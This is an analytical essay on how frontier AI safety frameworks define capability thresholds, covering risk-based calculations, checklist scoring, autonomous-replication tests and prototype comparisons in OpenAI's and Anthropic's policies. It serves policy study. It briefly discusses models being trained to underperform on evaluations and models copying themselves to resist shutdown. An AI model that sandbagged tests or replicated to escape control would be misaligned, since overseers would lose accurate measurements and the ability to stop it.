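The people who define a threshold may also gain from the decision about whether a model crosses it. An AI company that judges its own model to be under a threshold can sell the model sooner and spend less on protecting it. Of the 98 statements in the survey, experts most firmly rejected the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They agreed second most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

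Vague wording is therefore more dangerous in a safety framework than in a biology textbook. Jackson and colleagues find words like "significant" in many companies' thresholds, and whoever decides what such a word means would often have to pay for the safeguards.

Unlike bacteria on Mars, which couldn't have practised for the Viking experiments, an AI model may have been trained on the test it is given, either on purpose or because the questions leaked into its training data. A high score may then reflect practice more than the ability the test was meant to measure. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could also train its model to do badly. The surveyed experts broadly agreed (1.20) that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

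AI systems also change much faster than organisms do. In early 2025, according to Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and hold it to ransom. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group running a spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. A threshold drafted that spring to cover AI that assists low-skilled hackers would have been out of date by winter.

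A drafter can write down which harm the threshold is meant to prevent and check every proposed wording against that. Biologists defining life don't have this advantage. Life has no purpose, so critics of a definition had to test it against shared judgements, such as that mules are alive and flames are not.

### Working back from the harm

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in established risk management, people decide how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before they analyse particular dangers. AI developers have mostly started from capabilities and left the acceptable risk unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one company's capability threshold as a "pseudo risk tolerance". That company planned to measure its models' accuracy on biology benchmarks but didn't say what level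 of accuracy would be worrying.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that a developer first set a risk threshold and use it to help set a capability threshold. The developer would then rely mainly on the capability threshold when making decisions.

To get from a risk to a capability threshold, the drafter describes the path to the harm, finds the step that AI would make easier, and sets the threshold there. Meta's framework does this without estimating probabilities. One outcome it is meant to prevent is an AI system finding and exploiting critical flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them. In the matching scenario, the system finds flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so for much less than the black-market price. A model would need to reliably find and exploit vulnerabilities in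 complex, real-world code to do that, and evaluators can test for this ability.

The drafter can use probabilities to say how much of a capability is too much. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by multiplying how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, and the harm if it does. For deliberate attacks, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year.

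Suppose a drafter applies this to ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Without AI, 200 criminal groups make 50 attempts each a year, which is 10,000 attempts. To succeed, a group has to get into the company's network, which it manages 20% of the time. It then has to spread through the network unnoticed (10%) and force the victim to pay (50%). Each percentage assumes that the group has already managed the step before, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is

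0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01

One attempt in 100 succeeds, so there are 100 successful attacks a year. If each does $1 million of damage, the yearly loss is $100 million.

The drafter now stipulates that a new model may add at most another $100 million a year in losses. The attackers' bottleneck is spreading through the network, where they fail nine times out of ten, so AI has the most room to help them there. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends looking for steps like this, where attackers without AI rarely succeed, because they show which capabilities evaluators need to test. If the model helps only with that step, total losses reach the $200 million limit when the success rate there rises from 10% to 20%. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if criminal groups using it can spread unnoticed through a typical small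 company's network one time in five.

The drafter then needs an indicator. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark by difficulty and choose about five of them. For each task, they ask experts how likely attackers would be to succeed with a model that could do that task and all the easier ones. In the ransomware example, the indicator would be the task at which the experts' estimate reaches 20%.

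The same calculation shows how strong the safeguards must be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that any two of tolerable risk, capability level and safeguard level determine the third. If a later model raised the success rate to 40%, it would add $300 million a year, and the developer's safeguards would have to prevent two thirds of that.

### How far to trust the numbers

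The 20% line is less solid than it looks. The table shows how it changes when the drafter varies one assumption at a time and keeps the limit at an extra $100 million a year.

| Changed assumption | Success rate at which the model reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Each successful attack costs $10 million | 11% |
| Each successful attack costs $100,000 | Never, even at 100% |
| AI also leads to 50% more attempts | About 13% |
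| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 10%, the same as without AI |

In the last row, the model reaches the limit without making any criminal more skilled, simply because criminals try more often.

Errors this large are realistic. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would help with one of these, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine agreed to take part. One expert gave an estimate only a third as large as the figure for attacks without AI, which the expert seems to have ignored. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty.

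Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate several experts. The human and simulated estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The team advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions for now.

Their results also raise a problem for the advice to set the threshold at the bottleneck. Across the nine kinds of attack, the main source of extra risk varied between more attackers, a better chance of success, and greater damage. A drafter who watches only one step could miss a model whose main effect is to increase the number of attackers. It would be safer to base the threshold on the combined effect, or to add a separate threshold for the number of attacks.

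A sceptic might say that the calculation only makes a guess look scientific. An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten can't support a rule as strict as the US aviation limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed that there are no reliable ways to estimate AI risks (1.23), and were neutral (0.00) about a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold. Private-sector participants were also neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else). They may know better than others how poor the estimates are, or they may prefer not to be held to a stated limit.

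Koessler and colleagues agree that the estimates are unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A developer following this advice would use the estimate to choose which capabilities to test and roughly where to set the capability threshold, then judge the model against that threshold. It wouldn't withhold a model just because its estimated losses came to $210 million instead of $190 million.

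A threshold without numbers still rests on a guess. A developer that sets its threshold at "significant" help has assumed that any smaller amount is tolerable, but nobody outside the company can see the basis for that assumption. Written numbers are easier to correct. In a small trial, Murray, Barrett and colleagues gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, which have a historical record. No such record exists for checking estimates of how much a future model will help attackers.

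Nuclear regulators also rely on expert judgement where data is scarce, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* notes. But the machines they assess change slowly, and the operators aren't trying to cause an accident.

The reply justifies doing the calculation but not the 20% figure, because the inputs are too weak to support 20% over 15%. The calculation does show the drafter which assumptions matter most, such as the damage per attack, and gives a reason to look for a rule that depends on fewer of them. The drafter could state the limit as a ratio, for example that a model may at most double the expected losses. The damage per attack then cancels out, and the threshold stays at 20% whether an attack costs $100,000 or $10 million, though extra attempts would still lower it. But a ratio treats doubling a small loss the same as doubling an enormous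 one. It also can't be used for a harm that has never happened, because the baseline loss is zero and doubling it still gives zero.

Either kind of limit needs a baseline. If developers compare each new model with the world as it is, including the AI models already on sale, ten successive models could each add $90 million a year without crossing the threshold, even though together they would add $900 million. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A baseline fixed at a past date, like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, prevents it. But a developer using a fixed baseline may have to hold back a model while competitors with weaker safeguards release similar ones. The right baseline depends on whether the threshold is meant to limit the danger one model adds or the total danger.

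In the ransomware example, a drafter who wanted to limit the total damage could write: "We will have safeguards in place before criminals using AI can do more than twice the damage to small companies that they did in 2021." The drafter would still need to explain how to recognise a model that would make this possible.

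## Defining the threshold as a checklist

One way to recognise a dangerously capable model is to list what it would be able to do and test each item. The drafter also needs a scoring rule that sets how many items a model must pass to count as over the threshold. Changing this rule changes the threshold, even if the list stays the same.

### Scoring rules

The strictest rule requires every item on the list. A looser one requires a minimum number, such as any three out of five. A weighted sum gives each item a number of points and sets a pass mark for the total. The British driving test combines two of these rules. A learner fails for a single serious fault, or for more than 15 minor ones of any kind. A learner who hesitates at a junction can still pass by driving well otherwise, but one who drives through a red light cannot.

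If a model has to pass every item, each added item makes the threshold harder to reach, so a long and careful list can leave a dangerous model below the threshold. A model that passes 19 of 20 items doesn't cross it, even if the item it fails hardly matters. Under the looser rules, a model can make up for its weaknesses with its strengths. That is reasonable when one ability can replace another, but an attack is usually a chain of steps, and excelling at the first step doesn't make up for being unable to do the last.

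Suppose causing some harm takes five steps, and evaluators measure how often two models succeed at each step once the earlier ones have succeeded.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Average | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |

Both models average 50%, so both meet a threshold set at an average of 50%. But as in the ransomware example, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the success rates at each step. That is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%, for Model B and zero for Model A. A model that was equally good at every step would need a success rate of about 87% at each to complete the chain half the time.

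Multiplying isn't always enough either. If failure has no consequences and a model can try each step ten times, Model B gets through almost every time (99.5%), while Model A still never does. If a human accomplice can handle steps 4 and 5, Model A succeeds half the time and Model B only one time in eight. So the drafter can't choose a scoring rule without knowing who would be using the model and whether they could fail and try again, both of which belong in the threat model.

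### Autonomous replication

A model that could copy itself onto other computers and pay for its own upkeep would be hard to shut down. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, addressed this danger with a list of tasks in an appendix. Anthropic wrote that a model showed early signs of the ability to replicate "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate on the tasks". The test result therefore defined the threshold and was not just evidence that a model had met it.

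The appendix gave five tasks, which Anthropic called examples and placeholders. Each was a simpler precursor to replicating in the real world, and would take a competent but not world-class expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that a 10% success rate could probably be raised much higher without much trouble. A model that passed at least half of the tasks met the threshold.

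This rule could produce odd results. With five tasks, a model had to pass three. A model that succeeded once in ten tries at each of three tasks, and never at the other two, would meet the threshold with three successes in 50 attempts, or 6%. A model that succeeded every time at two tasks and never at the other three would not meet it, despite 20 successes, or 40%. If "aggregate success rate" had its ordinary meaning, neither would reach 50%. Luck also mattered, since a model with a true success rate of 10% at a task has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

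Anthropic meant the threshold to be cautious. It assumed in its tests that no human would try to stop the model, and it thought a model at this level would be unlikely to survive in the real world. Even so, Anthropic would pause training if a model met the threshold before certain security measures were in place. If it then found that the test had been too conservative and the model was not close to being dangerous, it could write new tests, but it had to amend the policy before resuming training.

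*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticises this threshold because passing half of the tasks is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. Anthropic had chosen the tasks with a threat model for replication in mind, but that model did not imply that danger began at three tasks out of five.

The list lasted about a year. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks with ones it thought were better, without updating the policy. It later acknowledged that one could read the policy as requiring an update. In October 2024 it demoted the replication threshold to a "checkpoint", defined as the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer trigger the stronger safeguards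 automatically.

Anthropic said it demoted this threshold because it now believed that models with these abilities, at the level it had first considered, would not need the stronger safeguards. It had set the threshold to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were. It also had two objections to lists of tests in general. Tests chosen in advance "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and its best tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board of directors to approve them beforehand. From then on, the company would instead have to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

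### Later tests of replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a longer list in April 2025. Its *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks covering four abilities that a replicating model would need: getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing itself on other computers, and continuing to run there. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. It reached that level on the hardest version of nine families.

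Under a rule like Anthropic's from 2023, the same model would have been over the threshold on the full set of tasks and just under it on the hardest versions. The institute didn't use such a rule. It concluded that none of the models it tested posed a credible threat of replicating, because they still had trouble with tasks like passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Like Model A in the table, a model can do well on most of the list and still be stopped by the abilities it lacks.

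A few months earlier, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University had announced the opposite conclusion in their paper's title, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested systems built on two freely downloadable models and reported that the one using Meta's model created a live, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the one using Alibaba's model did so in 90%.

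The claim is disputed, mostly over what replication means, since few people would be surprised that the models could do what they did in the experiment. The systems already had access to their own weights and to a computer that could run them. They didn't have to steal anything, earn money or avoid being switched off. They replicated if that means only producing a working copy, but not if it also requires a model to keep itself going. A red line at copying alone would be too broad, like the simpler definitions of life that include crystals because crystals repeat their own pattern.

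Models have improved since then. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported that two leading models had a success rate of over 60% on its replication tests, though it thought an attempt in real-world conditions was unlikely to succeed. There is still no agreed threshold for when replication becomes dangerous. Of the companies in METR's comparison, only Magic listed replication by name. None of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy is about replication, although a model that replicated might well fall under the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

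### Ten abilities and an AGI score

The replication list was short, and its drafters called it provisional. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) gives a much more thorough list. The paper defines AGI as an AI that thinks at least as well as a well-educated adult, across as wide a range of abilities. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow.

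Psychologists developed that theory by giving people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at remembering a string of digits also tend to be good at repeating it backwards, the two tests may draw on the same underlying ability. The theory sorts these abilities into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

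Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities worth ten points each. They scored two models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
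| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Much better models have come out since, but in August 2026 the website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still showed only these two. The scores therefore help show how the definition works, but not how close the newest models are to AGI.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points. The total lets a model make up for having no long-term memory by being very good at mathematics, whereas in people and in machines one failed part can hold back everything else. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

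average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are a model's scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, the result is the geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, much like the calculation for a chain of steps. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages them. GPT-5 falls from 58% (its total in the first version of the paper) to 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%.

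The principle is sound, but the 24% partly depends on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory should make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth, which raises the geometric mean to 16%. One thousandth would raise it to 31%, and nobody can measure a model's memory finely enough to tell a score of one millionth from a score of one thousandth.

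Fourati also notes that the stricter scores are closer to the models' results on some very hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5, for example, scored between 10% and 18% on one of them, depending on the version. But every test has its own scale, and the match would have disappeared if that benchmark's questions had been easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the basic objection that the total could mislead. They say that a model that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total, and say that equal weights are only one of many reasonable choices.

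The weights don't affect which models count as AGI, because a model must score 100% to qualify, and under any of these averages that requires full marks on every item. The definition is therefore a checklist in which every item is required, and the percentage is a way of reporting progress towards completing it. The weights would start to matter if a lawmaker attached a duty to a lower score, such as 80%.

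Requiring every item makes the definition very demanding. Moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately is one of the ten narrow abilities under "speed", and it is worth one point. An AI that matched a well-educated adult on everything else would score 99% and would not count as AGI.

Most people would fail too. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, which predates the ten-ability list, argues that definitions of AGI often demand more than almost any human can do, even though humans are the standard examples of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered every area they test, which takes much more than a college degree. Someone born deaf would lose most of the points for auditory processing, yet deaf people clearly have general intelligence. The list is meant for AI systems, so strictly speaking a person can't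 be a counterexample to it. But it's a bad sign if a test of general intelligence excludes most humans, the only beings known to have it.

### Whether a theory behind the list helps

Critics of checklist definitions of life complained that nobody could say why the items belonged together. The list of ten abilities is better in this respect, because psychologists have over a century of data showing that the abilities are distinct and that people who are good at one tend to be good at the others.

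But the data is about people, and the patterns the theory describes come from human brains and schooling. If a person is excellent at mathematics, an examiner can reasonably expect them to remember the examination the next day. The theory doesn't support the same inference about an AI. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very rare in a healthy adult.

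The theory also didn't determine which abilities went on the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with a list of 16 broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, because they wanted to measure minds rather than bodies, which is a sensible choice but not one the theory required.

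McGrew's list of 16 also combines storing and retrieving long-term memories into a single ability, which later versions of the theory split in two. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together and given nine abilities equal weight, the same GPT-5 model would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

Two lists drawn from the same theory can differ widely. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the theory behind the ten-ability list to measure how general an AI system is, but keeps only five areas. Four are kinds of reasoning, which together make up half of the score. Sensing and moving make up the other half, whereas movement counts for almost nothing in the ten-ability list. A system that reasoned perfectly but could not sense or move would score 50% on the five-area list.

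Testers also have to decide which aids a model may use. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give credit when a model makes up for a weak memory by searching documents or rereading a very long prompt. They regard these as workarounds that become expensive and break down on tasks that last for days or weeks. *A bad definition of AGI*, an essay from October 2025, calls this line arbitrary because GPT-5 was allowed to reason in writing before answering, which also uses a strength to make up for a weakness. The essay imagines an AI with four parts that are intelligent only when they work together, so a tester who switched off some parts to examine the others would find no intelligence.

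Whether to allow aids depends on what the threshold is for. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know what a model's mind is like, so it makes sense for them to remove the aids. A company worried about misuse wants to know what criminals could do with the model, and criminals would use every aid they could find. Anthropic's replication tests therefore gave the model the best tools, prompts and extra training the company knew of.

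That difference in purpose limits the AGI score's use as a threshold for danger. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "self-sustaining AI", which could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say such systems may arrive before or after AGI. A model could help start a pandemic without being able to keep a musical beat, an ability the AGI score includes under auditory processing. So a rule that required safeguards against biological weapons only after AGI was reached might take effect too late, even if everyone agreed on the score.

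People also disagree on how to define AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on human psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no verdict because there wasn't enough evidence about whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts may be open to argument. Still, better measurements clearly wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things. The disagreement becomes expensive when "AGI" is a term in a contract.

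### The five faults in both lists

Both lists have most of the faults that critics found in lists for life, though in different degrees.

| Fault | Replication tasks (2023) | Ten abilities (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Included models that Anthropic later decided did not need the safeguards | Excludes minds that most people would call generally intelligent |
| Unweighted items | Serious: any three tasks out of five were enough | Harmless at 100%, serious at any lower pass mark |
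| No explanation | Partial: the threat model explained the tasks but not the pass mark | Partial: the theory explains human abilities, not AI ones |
| Too narrow a sample | No examples at all | One example, humans |
| Premature fixing | Mild: Anthropic could change the tasks, and did | Mild for the tests, serious for the abilities |

The sample was even narrower for replication than it is for life, because in 2023 nobody had seen a model that could replicate and survive on its own. Anthropic had modelled its safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels, but it acknowledged that the highest biological levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the highest AI levels cover systems that nobody has built yet. The drafters had to imagine how a model would replicate, and they measured the difficulty of each task by how long it would take a human expert. A model might do some of those tasks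 easily but fail at something that no person would think to list.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their list on humans, which they call "the only existing example of general intelligence". With only one example, they can't tell which of the ten abilities any general intelligence would need and which ones humans happen to have because of how they evolved. Cleland sees the same weakness in definitions of life. Long-term memory storage seems likely to be necessary, since a system that can't learn from yesterday's work is at a disadvantage in most jobs. A sense of rhythm seems more likely to be something humans just happen to have. But the theory includes both as parts of human intelligence without distinguishing necessary abilities from incidental ones.

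Hendrycks and colleagues handle premature fixing better than critics of lists might expect. They specify kinds of task rather than particular sets of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. If a company has trained its model on the usual questions, an evaluator can rephrase them or write new ones. As a result, two evaluators may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and suggest that readers can judge for themselves whether a grader has been reasonable. That works in a public debate about progress, but less well when the grader is a company whose next release depends on the result.

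### What a fixed list is good for

The strongest defence of lists comes from critics of Anthropic's decision to give one up. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades AI companies on risk management, criticised Anthropic's October 2024 policy for replacing precise thresholds with qualitative descriptions and for leaving out details of the tests and safeguards. It thought these changes made the company less transparent and accountable, because outsiders would have to trust Anthropic to handle things properly, whereas before they could have checked a commitment.

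Anthropic's review of its first year under the old policy supports this criticism. When the company published the new policy, it listed the ways it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In one area, the tests had not been designed to show that the model was a set distance below the threshold, as the policy required. Outsiders knew about these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them. Once it had, the missed deadline was clearly a breach, whereas it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to make a good argument.

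A fixed list is also harder to reinterpret when a valuable model is close to the threshold, though the replaced tasks show that it can be done. Under the 2023 policy, a company that wanted to overrule a failed test had to change a public document first, and its critics could compare the two versions. Without a list, a few people might make the same decision in a meeting by agreeing that the evidence isn't quite strong enough.

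In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It nevertheless moved even further away from lists in its July 2026 policy, which no longer gives fixed lists of the safeguards that future models will need, because Anthropic has found that approach "overly rigid".

SaferAI and Anthropic can both be right. Outsiders lost a number they could check, but it was a poor measure of danger. Anthropic had decided it was the wrong number to use, and a wrong number gives little protection even if anyone can verify it.

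But Anthropic's reasons count much less against using a list to raise an alarm than against using one to define the threshold. "Overly conservative" tests do a lot of harm if passing them halts training, but little if it only obliges a company to publish an explanation within a month. Anthropic could have kept the list and the 50% pass mark for its new checkpoint, where a false alarm would have led only to more testing and preparation. Instead, the checkpoint referred to "a wide range" of tasks, and the policy didn't specify how many a model had to pass.

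## Defining the threshold by comparison with a typical case

A drafter can write a prototype definition by naming somebody who has the relevant abilities instead of listing the abilities. Few people could write down everything a good engineer does, but many could tell whether a new assistant is as useful as one.

### Prototypes, exemplars and clusters

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. For *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of various vehicles, fruits and pieces of furniture. Hardly any attribute belonged to every member of a category, but the most typical members shared the most attributes with the others. On this account, people decide whether an unfamiliar animal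 is a bird by comparing it with a prototype, a sort of average bird.

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer argued in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978) that people can classify things without using an average. They remember particular birds, called exemplars, and put a new animal in the category whose remembered examples it resembles most. To calculate how similar two things are, Medin and Schaffer score each matching feature as 1 and each mismatch between 0 and 1, with lower scores for mismatches on more important features, and then multiply the scores.

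Suppose a company compares an AI system with one of its engineers on four features: writing code, finding bugs, planning work and remembering last month's decisions. The system matches the engineer on everything except memory. Each match counts as 1. If the mismatch in memory counts as 0.9, the similarity is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the system is very similar to the engineer. If it counts as 0.1, the similarity is only 0.1. Psychologists can estimate these weights from the way people sort things, but someone drafting a threshold has to choose them.

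Anyone who defines a threshold by similarity to a typical case has to say which similarities matter, how much, and why, because similarities are easy to find. *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (Murphy and Medin, 1985) points out that plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms and can both be dropped. A definition by similarity can include the black swan that the checklist excluded, because it resembles other swans in almost everything but colour. But a birdwatcher who cared mostly about colour would still judge an egret to be closer to the typical swan than the black swan is.

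In *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999) and earlier work, the philosopher Richard Boyd described many natural kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some shared cause keeps them together. No single property is essential. A three-legged albino tiger is still a tiger because the same ancestry and process of development produced most of its other features. The shared cause also makes likeness useful for prediction, so someone who sees a tiger's stripes can expect it to have claws.

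"Mid-career engineer" is a cluster of this kind. Someone who has worked as an engineer for ten years can usually write code, and has probably also learned to notice when a project is failing and to remember what went wrong last time. An interviewer can test the coding and infer much of the rest. The interviewer can't make the same inference about an AI model, because it learned to code in a different way.

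### A mid-career engineer for every researcher

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for models that help to improve AI. A model reaches it if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security controls. It also treats the threshold as a deadline for progress on safety research, before models reach the "Critical" level, at which they could do AI research without people.

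This definition compares a model's effect on research with an engineer's, rather than comparing their features, which avoids some of the difficulty of deciding how much each feature should count. Poor memory, for example, counts against a model only as far as it slows research down. A system could also reach the threshold without resembling an engineer, since several mediocre agents might together contribute as much as one good engineer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour.

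Nobody knows how much faster OpenAI would progress if it hired an experienced engineer for each of its researchers, because it has never tried. Two evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether this reference case means 20% more progress or twice as much. The model's effect is also hard to measure. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began tracking this in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, which may explain some of the increase.

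OpenAI has nevertheless reached verdicts. In 2025 it judged that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under this version of the framework, were below High. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra meets High, the first model released outside the company to do so, and that its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol does not (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

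Outsiders can't easily check this sort of verdict, because the evidence comes from the daily work of OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that in the report on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the framework's only risk category without external evaluators. The vagueness matters less than it might, since a false alarm mostly leads to better security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the level is not too high, because the self-improvement abilities of models below it aren't frightening.

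OpenAI has a second milestone, the "automated research intern", which it announced it had reached in September 2026. This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ten weeks later, OpenAI had the equivalent of a mid-career engineer for everyone. Despite their names, the two milestones are not levels on a single scale, because the intern is defined by the tasks it can do and the engineer by how much difference it makes.

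### Replacing an entry-level researcher

Anthropic's May 2025 policy used a stricter comparison. A model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to strengthen its security and make an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own aims.

"Remote-only" was a sensible condition because it meant evaluators should ignore obvious differences between a model and an employee, such as the model's inability to walk into the office. "Fully" caused more difficulty. Fully replacing someone means doing every part of their job, so the threshold was really an unwritten checklist on which every item was required.

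For a while, Anthropic could accept that a model was below the threshold without comparing it to a typical case, as long as the model hadn't reached the software-engineering checkpoint that replaced the replication threshold. This works only while models fail that easier test. By February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold, it had to rely on judgements more subjective than it liked.

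Anthropic's solution was to use a different reference case, Claude Opus 4.5. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model could replace a researcher. Opus 4.5 is an exemplar in Medin and Schaffer's sense, a real case that evaluators can examine. They can give it and a new model the same tests on the same day. Developers also build successive models in similar ways, so the abilities of two such models are more likely to cluster alike than those of a model and a graduate.

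This comparison is not tied to harm. A model that is better than Opus 4.5 can be quite safe, and one that is no better can still be dangerous in the wrong setting. The comparison is a suitable trigger for a duty to write a report, but it would be a poor reason to stop a training run.

By July 2026 Anthropic had removed the entry-level researcher from its policy. Its research threshold now refers to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or to a dramatic speed-up in AI progress.

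### Replacing a world-leading specialist

Anthropic has also changed the reference case in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the May 2025 version, the threshold was met if a model could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to near the level of a world-class, state-backed programme. Since a revision in May 2026, the reference case has been an individual specialist. The threshold is now met if a well-resourced team could use the model to complete a project that would otherwise require recruiting "one of a small number" of world-leading specialists.

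Footnotes give the details of the comparison. A "small number" means, for example, hundreds. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. "Otherwise" refers to a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Anthropic uses another exemplar for the size of the harm, an event with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

The three questions about likeness can all be answered for this threshold. The similarity that matters is supplying scarce expertise, the model has to supply enough of it for the team to finish, and the reason is that Anthropic believes this expertise is currently the main barrier to such weapons. A model needn't resemble the specialist in other ways, such as being able to supervise students or run a laboratory. Anthropic made the revision so that the threshold would "better track the threat model of concern".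 The revised threshold compares a model with a typical case, but most of its content comes from an account of how the harm would happen.

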